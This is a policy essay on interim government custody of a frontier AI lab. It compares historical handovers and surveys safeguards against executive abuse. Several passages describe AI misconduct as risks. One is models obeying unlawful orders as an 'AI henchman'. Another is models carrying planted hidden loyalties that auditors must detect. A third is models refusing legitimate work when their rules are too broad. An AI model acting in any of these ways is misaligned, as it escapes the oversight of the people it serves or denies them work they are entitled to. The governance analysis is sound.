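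The United States and the Soviet Union both continued their weapons programmes during the talks. The US stockpile grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners and ended the US monopoly without a handover.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would probably have failed even if Baruch had proposed a different sequence, because mistrust had been growing since early 1945 and the two powers were in conflict around the world. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and Moscow was also trying to learn more about the American programme. The United States never had to decide whether to honour its offer, because the offer depended on an agreement that was never reached. A custodian that promises to share a lab once everyone accepts its safety rules could likewise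 keep the lab for years without breaking its promise.

### Intelsat, 1964–73

Intelsat, the first global communications satellite system, is the most encouraging precedent for interim custody. The United States dominated it under a temporary agreement, then accepted a permanent one that took away its majority. MacAskill modelled the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal on this history.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says the United States had the leading satellite technology and enough money to build a system alone. Congress had created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962. Comsat was a private company whose shares were split between telephone carriers and the public, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. The government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it feared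 that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. A network that looked American-owned would have worked against some of these aims.

The United States needed other countries' cooperation for a global system, because an international body allocated radio frequencies on the basis of one vote per country and the system required ground stations on foreign soil. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc instead.

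The parties signed the interim agreement on 20 August 1964. The UK Foreign Office's text of the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives Comsat a quota of 61.0%, which set both its share of ownership and its votes. Britain came next with 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Comsat also managed the system. Its quota would shrink as new members joined, but their combined original quotas could not exceed 17%. Comsat could therefore never fall below

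61.0 × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 50.6%

Comsat had a majority of the votes but could not decide everything alone. On 14 kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, budgets and large contracts, a proposal needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than Comsat's own votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so Comsat also needed some European support. If the members could not agree within 60 days, the requirement on some of these matters fell to 8.5 points. Comsat could then win with those three alone, so Europe could delay the system but not stop it. Members rarely tested these rules because they made most decisions unanimously.

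The United States had secured favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. The interim committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, the United States had to convene a conference within three months of the report, and the parties aimed to have the new arrangements in force by 1 January 1970. Those arrangements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give all parties a chance to influence policy. The interim agreement did not require the United States to give up its majority. If the talks failed, the interim agreement would continue until a permanent one replaced it.

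This default favoured the United States, which could have kept its majority by prolonging the negotiations. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* observed that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system", while the United States had a monopoly on rockets and communications technology. All sides expected that lead to shrink. The Americans therefore cared most about early decisions, such as which type of orbit to use, and were willing to accept less influence later.

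When the conference opened in February 1969, the United States wanted to keep Comsat as manager "at least for the present" and to give the assembly of members little importance, according to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a government briefing paper. The chairman of the American delegation hoped to finish in one meeting, but the negotiations took 27 months, one of the American participants told the COMSAT History Project. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in early 1970, and the parties agreed on the final text in May 1971.

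| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Definitive agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0% at first, never below about 50.6% | Based on use of the system, capped at 40% |
| Major decisions | Largest member's votes plus 12.5 points | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors |
| Could the United States block alone? | Yes | No, if every other governor agreed |
| Owner of the satellites | Members, in shares | Intelsat itself |
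| Manager | Comsat | Comsat under contract, then Intelsat's own staff |

The United States lost more voting power than the fall in its share from 61% to 40% suggests. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), a governor with 40% of the votes could prevent the others from reaching two-thirds. But a proposal could also pass if all but three governors supported it, however few votes those supporters had. The American governor therefore needed at least three allies to block a proposal.

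The new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, about three years late. It needed approval from two-thirds of the parties, holding two-thirds of the quotas, according to the UN Treaty Series. The United States held more than half the quotas, so no agreement could have come into force without its consent. It may have consented partly because any country could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, and a global network would have been worth much less without its foreign ground stations.

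Control of daily operations moved more slowly than control of votes. Intelsat had six years to build its own executive staff, and until then COMSAT planned satellite purchases, negotiated contracts and arranged launches (COMSAT 1974). COMSAT's term as manager ended in 1979. Satellite technology changes slowly enough for a six-year transition to be harmless, but a custodian state that kept running a frontier lab for six years after its formal transfer could build several generations of models before the new owners took over.

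### Internet names and addresses, 1998–2016

The American government's special authority over the internet grew out of the little-noticed technical task of giving computers on a network the unique names and numbers they need. In 1972 Jon Postel, then a graduate student in California, suggested appointing a "numbering czar" for ARPANET, the military-funded network that preceded the internet, according to the Internet Society's *An Extended Timeline with Citations and Commentary*. The work became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA. It came to include managing the root zone, the master list of address endings such as .com and .uk. A contract gave the US Commerce Department the right to approve every change to that list.

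The US government decided early that it should not keep this role. Officials published a plan in January 1998 and a final policy in June, both described in eco's *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency*. They recognised that a national government was poorly suited to coordinating a fast-changing global network, so a new private non-profit body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), would take over. In the June policy, officials said they hoped to finish the handover before 2000 and set 30 September 2000 as the "outside" date.

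That date passed, and the Commerce Department kept extending its agreements with ICANN. At first it could plausibly say that the new body was not ready. But in 2005, George W. Bush's administration announced that the United States would "maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root zone. No treaty or statute prevented the administration from replacing its predecessor's plan with a permanent claim to that role.

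Foreign pressure gave the United States more reason to end its oversight of ICANN. Some governments wanted to move ICANN's functions to an intergovernmental body, and in 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made the US position harder to defend. That October the leaders of ICANN and the other main technical bodies met in Montevideo and called for faster globalisation of ICANN and IANA. On 14 March 2014 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) announced that it would give up its role.

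American officials instead presented the decision as the last step in a long-standing commitment to privatise the system (NTIA, *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition*, 2016). Both explanations are probably partly true. The 1998 plan explains why ICANN was available to take over, but not why the handover started in 2014 rather than 2004.

NTIA also decided who could receive the functions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* explains that NTIA would reject any proposal to replace its role with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation. Engineers, companies, civil society groups and governments spent two years designing the replacement for NTIA's role, with 800 hours of meetings and more than 32,000 emails, according to ICANN. ICANN's board sent the proposals to NTIA on 10 March 2016.

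Opposition in Congress nearly delayed the handover again. Congress had barred NTIA from spending money to give up its role, but the last ban expired with the contract on 30 September 2016. Senator Ted Cruz campaigned against the plan, and four states sued. On the contract's final day, a federal judge refused to intervene. NTIA could have extended the contract to 2019 but let it lapse, and ICANN took over on 1 October.

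Unlike at Intelsat, the Commerce Department had to act to keep control, because its authority would end if it did nothing. The power it gave up was also small. It had almost never rejected a change, and abusing its approval right might have prompted others to build a separate root and split the internet.

The United States kept some influence after the transfer. ICANN remains a California corporation, and its accountability rules depend on California law, as the NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Explained* emphasised to reassure American critics. A foreign government could reasonably ask whether a body under American law had become independent of the United States. It could ask the same about a frontier lab incorporated in California, with much more at stake.

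### South West Africa, 1920–90

South Africa captured the German colony of South West Africa during the First World War. On 17 December 1920 the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate over the territory, as a trustee rather than an owner. South Africa could govern the territory as an integral part of its own, but it had to promote the inhabitants' well-being and report to the League each year. The mandate set no end date and did not explicitly promise independence.

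When the League dissolved in 1946, the trustee no longer had a supervisor. The territory's legislature, which only white voters elected, asked to join South Africa, and the South African government agreed. The United Nations rejected the request and asked South Africa to accept a trusteeship under UN supervision. The South African government argued that the mandate had ended with the League and that it had no duty to sign a new agreement, as Africa Portal's *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023) explains.

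The International Court of Justice rejected the first part of this argument on 11 July 1950. According to the court's summary of *International Status of South West Africa*, the mandate had survived the League and South Africa still had its obligations under it. But the judges did not find that South Africa had to place the territory under the new trusteeship system, and it kept the territory.

The legal dispute went on for another two decades without getting South Africa to leave. Ethiopia and Liberia brought a case to the International Court of Justice in November 1960, and the court dismissed it in 1966 because the two countries had no legal right to bring it. The UN General Assembly then terminated the mandate, but South Africa ignored the decision, as South African History Online recounts. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the court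 advised that South Africa was occupying Namibia illegally and had to leave at once, but it stayed for almost 19 more years.

South Africa wanted to keep the territory because it had diamonds and white settlers, and because South African commanders wanted a buffer beyond their own border. Keeping it became more expensive as the war against Namibian guerrillas spread into Angola and foreign sanctions increased. In December 1988 South Africa agreed to leave in a deal that also removed Cuban troops from Angola. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, nearly 40 years after the court's first opinion. South Africa kept Walvis Bay, the coast's only deep-water port, until 1994 under a separate colonial claim.

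The mandate's terms do not explain this outcome by themselves. New Zealand held Western Samoa under nearly the same kind of mandate, but it accepted UN trusteeship and left in 1962. The outcomes differed because of how much each government wanted to keep the territory it held and what it was willing to endure to do so.

### American railways, 1917–20

The railways are a useful contrast because the American government seized them and then gave them back. In the winter of 1917, freight trains were stuck across the eastern United States while the army needed supplies for the war in Europe. On 28 December, President Woodrow Wilson used a wartime power in a 1916 army spending law to take over most of the country's railways. William McAdoo, the treasury secretary, became their director general.

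Congress set the terms of the railway seizure within three months. The Federal Control Act of 21 March 1918 guaranteed the owners an income equal to their average over the three years to June 1917. It also required the government to return the railways no later than 21 months after the president proclaimed that ratifications of a peace treaty had been exchanged. The companies kept their legal identity, their shareholders and most of their managers, so it was clear who would get the railways back when federal control ended.

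McAdoo asked Congress in December 1918 to extend federal control of the railways for five years, and the railway unions supported a plan for permanent public ownership. Congress adopted neither proposal. The government was losing money on the railways, shippers resented higher rates, and the owners wanted their property back. On 24 December 1919 Wilson announced that he would return the railways on 1 March 1920, and he did. The Transportation Act, which he signed on 28 February, supported the companies' income for six months and gave federal regulators more power over them.

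Wilson returned the railways early because keeping them had become a burden, not because the statutory deadline required it. The Senate refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States had no completed peace treaty with Germany until November 1921, so under the Act's formula the government could have kept the railways until August 1923. A law that ended custody of a lab a fixed time "after the emergency" could allow a similar delay, and a government that found the lab useful would not have Wilson's reason to return it early.

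### Why some transfers succeeded

The railways, unlike the other assets, went back to their former owners in the same country. Their return shows that a democratic government can undo a seizure, but it is little evidence that one would hand an asset to foreigners.

| Asset and holder | Promise | Holder's incentives | Outsiders' leverage | Planned end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons, United States | Transfer in stages, if others accepted controls | Military advantage over the Soviet Union | A rival Soviet programme | None | No transfer; monopoly ended in August 1949 |
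| Intelsat, United States | Renegotiate permanent terms | Strong early influence, with a lead likely to shrink | Frequencies, ground stations and a right to leave | 1 January 1970 | New terms on 12 February 1973 |
| Internet names, United States | Transfer to a private non-profit | Little practical power and rising diplomatic cost | Calls for UN control or a split network | 30 September 2000 | Transfer on 1 October 2016 |
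| South West Africa, South Africa | Govern as a trustee | Minerals, settlers and a military buffer | Court opinions, sanctions and war | None | Independence on 21 March 1990 |
| Railways, United States | Return to the owners | Financial losses after the war | Congress, courts and shareholders | 21 months after peace | Return on 1 March 1920 |

These governments gave up control when it was worth little to them or seemed likely to be worth less, and none made a large sacrifice just to keep a promise. The American government lost money on the railways and got little practical use from its authority over the root zone. At Intelsat it gave up something more valuable, but it had already used its early influence to choose the kind of system it wanted. South Africa left only after the harm it suffered from staying had grown for decades. In the simple model of a custodian's choice, either the value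 of control, V, was low or the expected punishment, qL, was high.

Governments also gave up control more easily when they could keep some of it. The United States remained Intelsat's largest member, ICANN stayed in California, and federal regulators gained authority over the railways. This makes the successes more believable as models for American policy but less reassuring for everyone else, since a custodian state may agree to a handover precisely because the terms leave it with substantial influence.

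Once the holder was willing, a transfer could happen much sooner if a working recipient already existed. Intelsat already had members, money and satellites when the permanent talks began. ICANN had been doing the technical work since 1998, and the railway companies had never stopped existing. The Atomic Development Authority, however, existed only on paper. In the case of South West Africa, the League of Nations dissolved, and South Africa exploited the gap by denying that the United Nations had taken its place. A plan for AI custody that put off creating the multilateral body would resemble these two failures in this respect.

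Deadlines had less effect on when interim arrangements ended than one might expect. Intelsat missed its target by three years and the internet transition missed its target by 16, while the government returned the railways well before the law required. Deadlines were still of some use. Intelsat's forced the US government to call a conference that it might otherwise have postponed. The rules for what happened after a deadline mattered at least as much. Intelsat's interim terms continued automatically, which rewarded delay, whereas the final internet contract ended unless officials chose to extend it.

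Court rulings helped least where the losing government could ignore them. South Africa defied the judges in The Hague because they had no police to enforce their rulings and the country's strongest trading partners were slow to punish it. American railway owners could go to American courts, and the government depended on Congress for money. An interim custodian of an AI lab might face strong courts at home and weak ones abroad. The company's former owners would then be better protected than the countries waiting for the handover.

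### How far the comparison reaches

Five cases are too few to show how often such promises succeed, and a different selection could make temporary control look more or less dependable. Britain called its 1882 occupation of Egypt temporary but kept troops there until 1956. The United States promised in 1977 to hand over the Panama Canal by the end of 1999, and did so on time. The explanations above are also easier to construct once the outcomes are known. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly treat their own subject as a single observation that one large shock could have changed. They recommend learning from how officials reasoned and bargained rather than from the final result.

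The nuclear comparison has attracted the most criticism because politicians use it so freely. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (29 September 2026), Gibbons argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the idea of a Manhattan Project itself. In her view, Washington needs time and room to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

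Gibbons does find the analogy useful in one respect, which is that both arrangements put enormous responsibility on one person. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But unlike a nuclear launch, which kills directly, a released model does most of its damage later, when other people misuse it. Nothing in the nuclear world resembles giving the public a powerful tool that anyone can adapt. Her worry about giving one person so much responsibility also applies to state custody, which could put the nuclear arsenal and the AI under the same person.

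In *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), the historian Adam Tooze argues that people reach for history when they are uncertain and usually choose stories with reassuring endings. The nuclear arms race is such a story, because the world survived it. Intelsat deserves similar suspicion, because advocates of an international project value it partly for having ended well. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), a podcast, draws on nuclear history to argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

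These objections apply more to using the Manhattan Project as a model for building AI than to studying the Baruch negotiations, in which two suspicious governments argued over who should give something up first. That dispute would be harder to settle today because inspectors could watch a bomb being dismantled, but they could not be sure that a government had deleted every copy of a model's weights. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, so a custodian would have to take the technology from a company before it could promise to pass it on.

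The most important difference between these cases and AI is how quickly the asset might strengthen its holder. Satellites did not design better satellites, and control of the internet's root zone did not make the United States harder to resist. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. The United States accepted Intelsat's bargain because it expected its lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that a government expecting its dominance in AI to grow may be less willing to accept a similar bargain.

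Allies now have an advantage they lacked in 1964, because the United States needs foreign chips and chipmaking machines to develop AI, whereas it did not depend on their technology then. Forethought thinks this might make negotiations slower than Intelsat's, since allies could hold out for better terms.

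## Safeguards inside the custodian state

Allies that supply chips can pressure a custodian state, but they may learn of an abuse late and take months to respond. Until the handover, the people best placed to stop a leader from misusing the lab are the custodian's own legislators, judges, auditors and staff. Most plans for helping them come from American authors and rely on American institutions. The plans' shared weakness is that the executive often appoints the people who operate a safeguard, controls which secrets they see, or can ask a friendly legislature to repeal it.

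Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published in 2026, calls for a ready-made plan for a "coup-proof" government AI project. A government would probably set up such a project in a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever template exists. The plan would include boards with several stakeholders, oversight that works on classified material, outside audits, sunset clauses, and access guarantees that stop one company from controlling the whole supply of AI. How well these measures work would depend largely on their design, which Forethought leaves to others.

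| Safeguard | What it should stop | Who operates it | How the executive could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board with binding votes | One official approving dangerous training or uses | Technical experts, or members from several institutions | Dismiss members or leave seats empty |
| Sunset clause | Custody that continues by default | The legislature | Win renewal in a crisis, or rely on another legal power |
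| Outside audit | Hidden loyalties and false safety claims | Legislative auditors and independent specialists | Refuse clearances or withhold files |
| Usage logs | Secret use of the models against opponents | Courts and legislative committees | Run an unlogged copy |
| Protected whistleblowing | Abuses that officials conceal | Staff and legislators | Revoke clearances or prosecute the source |
| Limits on money, lobbying and domestic use | A project that buys influence or targets citizens | Legislature and courts | Move the work to another agency |
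| Law-following AI | Unlawful orders that a person might have refused | Developers, testers and courts | Retrain the model or reinterpret the law |
| Access for several firms | A state monopoly on capable models | Companies under licence | Withhold new models or cancel licences |

In China, these measures would restrain officials below the party leadership much more than the leadership itself.

### A board that the president can dismiss

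Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and then designed an internal structure for a centralised American project. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the power to approve or block training a large model beyond a new compute threshold and using a new model inside the project. Researchers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, before and after the main training run, before any internal use, and before the model received new permissions. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, but only the board could make the final decision to resume it.

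Hastings-Woodhouse models her proposed AI board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse would make the AI board's decisions binding.

The Supreme Court weakened this design on 29 June 2026, when it held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect the members of any similar commission that exercises executive power. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition",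 which a new AI board would lack. The justices did not fully define executive power, but a body that decides what a government laboratory may build would be hard to describe as having none, so a president could probably dismiss members who voted against a training run.

Congress can still set quorums and require supermajority votes, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the options Congress has left. Whether these rules help depends on what happens when the board cannot meet. If the project may proceed unless the board objects, a president gains freedom by emptying the board. If the project needs the board's approval, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's design, it cannot legally train its next large model while the board is empty. But a quarrel over appointments could then also stop useful work, and a president who said that China was about to win would press Congress to drop the approval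 requirement.

American legislators probably could not sit on such a board. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a panel of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports. Legislators would have to act from outside the board, through budgets, hearings and access to the models. A parliamentary system, in which ministers already sit in the legislature, would have more freedom to put legislators on the board.

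Hastings-Woodhouse limits her board to technical safety, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful itself, and leaves the wider risk of concentrated power outside her scope. Her board could stop an unsafe model, but it couldn't stop the government from using a safe one against the opposition. Davidson and colleagues address that problem more directly by calling for legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee any centralised project. They also argue that if the public cannot have a powerful capability, trusted people outside the executive, including legislators from several parties, should get the same access as the head of state.

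### Auditors, forecasters and a plan for a coup

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes four specialised units. An internal audit team would check that staff follow the safety rules and that the rules work. She suggests a Special Inspector General. Congress created such offices to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. Inspectors general can demand records and issue subpoenas, but the president can remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

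The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is safer from this, because it works for Congress and the president cannot dismiss its head. It has examined urgent public-private programmes before, including Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine effort. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts it has enough AI expertise, and Forethought wants Congress to strengthen its ability to audit AI in national security.

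A risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe before every major step and forecast the risk several steps ahead. It would not manage the risks itself, because people who have to justify continuing may underestimate the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no well-established way to make such estimates.

A geopolitics unit would track foreign AI projects and prepare for crises. It would be separate from the teams building the AI, because they could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed they had rushed because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. Independent estimates would also help a legislature decide whether to prolong custody, since a foreign threat is the executive's most likely reason for requesting an extension.

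This unit would write detailed plans for an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, theft of the weights, and an "internal coup" by people in the project. Its response to a coup might include an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Either could work against rogue scientists or managers. But Hastings-Woodhouse suggests placing the unit in the Defense Department, which answers to the president, and she does not say who would order the intervention if the president were among the plotters.

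The fourth unit, perhaps at Sandia National Laboratories, would develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement on AI. It would need less secrecy than the main project, so foreign scientists could take part. It would do little to restrain a president at home, but other states would need its methods to check what the custodian state told them.

Outside auditors need deep access to find a hidden loyalty in a model. Davidson and colleagues propose giving them the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the training code with a full history of changes. Classification makes this hard, because the executive decides who gets a security clearance and could keep out a critical auditor without giving a reason. Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, but few could inspect a model without expert staff, who need clearances.

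### Logs and people who report abuse

Forethought wants a law requiring comprehensive logs of government AI use. The logs would count as federal records, and software would flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. Contracts often forbid an AI company from keeping the government's data, so it may have no way to notice misuse.

Logs can reveal an official's purpose when a single request does not. Davidson and colleagues point out that an official who asks an AI to find a flaw in a computer system may want to repair it or break into it. The purpose is much easier to judge from requests over many sessions, read alongside the official's duties. If a president prosecuted her opponents over genuine tax errors, the logs would show whether she had searched her supporters' files as thoroughly.

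A log covers only the copies of a model that write to it, so someone with the weights and spare compute could run another copy in secret. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people to approve access to any model without safeguards, and storing a digital fingerprint of the weights in several places so that auditors can detect tampering. A fingerprint would not reveal a second copy, so auditors would also have to check how all of the project's compute is used.

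Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for staff with safety concerns, modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A panel of three from outside the employee's chain of command would hear the case, and a representative could speak for the employee to protect their anonymity. It is unclear whether whistleblower law covers such channels, and the government's Office of Special Counsel has called the question "untested". Contractors are protected if they report a "substantial and specific danger", but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. One proposal she cites would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

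An internal channel is little use when the complaint is about the people at the top. Forethought therefore wants national security staff to be free to take complaints to Congress. They would still need protection from retaliation. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears many retaliation cases for federal employees, but it is not independent of the president. The Supreme Court has let Trump dismiss its members, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A right to go straight to a federal court would be harder to undermine.

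As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be there to report wrongdoing. Davidson and colleagues suggest training AI to alert independent outsiders if someone asks it for help with a coup. The executive would have an interest in controlling who received those alerts.

### Do sunset clauses end emergency powers?

A sunset clause would end custody on a set date unless the legislature voted to continue it. Supporters would have to defend custody in public, and opponents would not need a majority to end it. Governments have attached such clauses to emergency powers for decades, and the results have been mostly discouraging.

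The weakest time limit on executive power lets the executive renew that power itself. American presidents can do this every year under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, as they have with the Iran emergency. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, it has also needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden already planned to end it in May.

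Requiring a fresh vote to extend temporary powers is better, though legislators often vote yes. Britain passed a "temporary" anti-terrorism act in 1974, and Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2001. The French parliament extended the state of emergency of November 2015 six times, then put milder versions of several of its powers into ordinary law. The Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent.

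Some powers do lapse. Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the US government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 critics used an approaching expiry date to force an end to the practice. Congress let the broader power behind it expire in 2020. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act ended on schedule in March 2022, when the government no longer wanted them.

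These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, so we can't estimate a renewal rate from them. In most of them, the legislature renewed a power while the executive wanted it and the threat still seemed real. Both conditions would probably hold for a frontier lab, because as the date approached, the lab would become more useful and foreign labs would look more dangerous. A sunset clause is most likely to work if AI progress is slow or if someone exposes an abuse before the vote.

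Congress could make custody harder to renew each time. South Africa's constitution does this for states of emergency, which last 21 days at first. Parliament can extend them by up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60%. A rising threshold would eventually give the opposition a veto over custody, as long as it still held enough seats.

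The law must also specify what happens if the vote fails. A curfew can just end, but a lab still has weights, staff and running models, and an executive could keep them while arranging an "orderly" transfer. A better clause would stop large training runs on the expiry date and name who receives the assets. It should end the government's powers but leave the oversight in place. Congress did the opposite with the independent counsel, a court-appointed prosecutor who could investigate senior officials. It put an expiry date on the law creating that office and let the law lapse in 1999.

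### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Officials and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but AI that replaced them might obey it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in sensitive government roles should serve their superiors only within the law. It contrasts such agents with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so benefits its boss.

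The threat of punishment restrains people but not AI agents. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prison warden who withholds medicine, permanently damaging an inmate's eyesight. The inmate can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. But an AI warden is not a "person" under the relevant statute, and the state itself may be immune, in which case the inmate gets nothing. The paper reports that few of the scholars present disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters human officials, though they disagreed about how well it would work for companies.

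*Law-Following AI* therefore recommends requiring agencies to show through testing that an AI agent reliably follows core constitutional and criminal law before they use it in a sensitive role. Congress could also declare void any official act by an agent that had not passed. The agent would not have to obey every minor rule, and it could sometimes take an action whose legality was uncertain.

It is hard to guarantee that a *law-following* AI will obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that developers cannot simply make unlawful conduct impossible, because they train advanced AI rather than program it with fixed rules. A test covers only the situations that the testers thought of, and a government that controls the lab could retrain a model after it passed. The law would therefore have to require a new test after every significant change.

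Some abuses are legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that actions harmless when a person takes them may do serious damage when AI takes them at superhuman speed or scale. A model specification can forbid some of these actions directly. Forethought proposes, as a minimum, that government AI should not help undermine the constitutional order, though it admits this is hard to assess. Davidson and colleagues would also bar government AI from serving a party's interests or putting a hidden loyalty into the next model, whether or not a law forbids it. If the rules are too broad, the AI will refuse legitimate work, which gives officials a respectable reason to remove the rules.

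In an autocracy, law-following AI could make matters worse. It would always enforce whatever the ruler enacted, including orders to report dissidents, whereas a sympathetic policeman might choose not to.

### Who interprets the law, and who edits the specification?

An AI that follows the law needs some way to decide what the law means. Davidson and colleagues consider three. The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, but those people might have intentions that nobody else knew about. It could defer to a committee or a court, but that body could then take power by issuing rulings, whereas soldiers today would not obey a supreme court that declared itself the government. Or the AI could use its own judgement, but it might then act on a loophole that no sensible person would accept. Davidson and colleagues see more promise in having the AI predict what a committee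 would decide in good faith, and they recommend testing it in advance on a huge number of strange cases.

*Law-Following AI* describes problems with having an AI decide what is lawful by predicting how courts would rule. Many rules that bind a president never come before a judge. The AI would also have to ignore the chance that a judge is bribed or the president grants a pardon, since neither makes an act lawful. If every government AI followed the latest ruling, a single district judge could change the behaviour of all of them at once, so the article suggests sending such disputes to three judges chosen at random from around the country.

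The president's power to interpret the law is a harder problem. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions on the president's behalf that bind the executive branch. If government AI had to accept them, a president could get a loyal lawyer to declare a seizure of power legal. But if Congress let the AI reject them, a court might rule that Congress had intruded on the president's authority. *Law-Following AI* leaves the question open. The Slaughter ruling, which treats all executive power as the president's, probably makes a court more likely to rule against Congress.

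Anyone who can edit the specification can delete the rule that others are trying to interpret. Davidson and colleagues want several institutions to see the full text and the public to see a redacted version, but seeing the text would not give them the right to approve changes. Congress could require the board's consent to any amendment and a waiting period during which legislators from both parties could examine it. These requirements would protect only the document, because researchers routinely retrain models for ordinary work, and any researcher doing so could produce a version that ignored the specification. Davidson and colleagues would therefore divide development among separate teams and have several people review all the code.

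### Limits on the project and access for other firms

Hadshar and Davidson, in a study for Forethought, suggest keeping the project small. It would do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. A court or an opposition party could then buy capable AI from a supplier that the president did not run. The companies would still depend on the project for their models, and their versions would inherit any hidden loyalty in the originals.

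The proposed safeguards would bar the project from lobbying and media investment and restrict its right to make money. The restriction on making money may matter most, because a project that relies on an annual budget has to satisfy the legislature every year, while one that sells AI to the whole economy could fund itself.

Limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons would address force more directly. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a revolt. They also suggest that no one person should command enough of these weapons to stage a coup. Forethought notes that the main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. Congress would at least have to vote to repeal a statute.

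Hadshar and Davidson object that a government can drop a policy more easily than a company can ignore its rivals, and this applies to all these limits. A licensed firm would also be in a weak position to complain, because losing its licence might leave it with no model and no other customers. Anthropic had both when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Giving several companies the weights outright would be much harder to reverse, but it would also give thieves more targets.

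### What must exist before control changes hands

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power, but they still expect the protections to help. No leader can remove all of them alone, and some become hard to remove once they work smoothly and people understand why they exist. A leader who never sees an opportunity to seize power may also never think of trying. Protections adopted early have more time to become established, and a legislature has the most bargaining power while the executive still needs its funding and legal authority.

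The law that authorises custody should set its end date, the majority needed to renew it and what happens to the lab's assets. The board should be in office before the government takes over, with a rule that no new frontier model goes ahead without its approval. By then, auditors also need their clearances, as well as a fingerprint of the weights and a copy of the specification to compare later versions with. Logging has to start on the first day because nobody can reconstruct missing records later. Staff must know which legislators they can legally talk to. Any other frontier labs need a legal right to keep training models, since a lab that has lost its researchers and chips could not restart in time to act as a check.

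Other measures can come later. Verification methods and risk forecasts will improve with practice. Tests for law-following AI must be ready before AI replaces officials or soldiers, but that may happen some time after custody begins.

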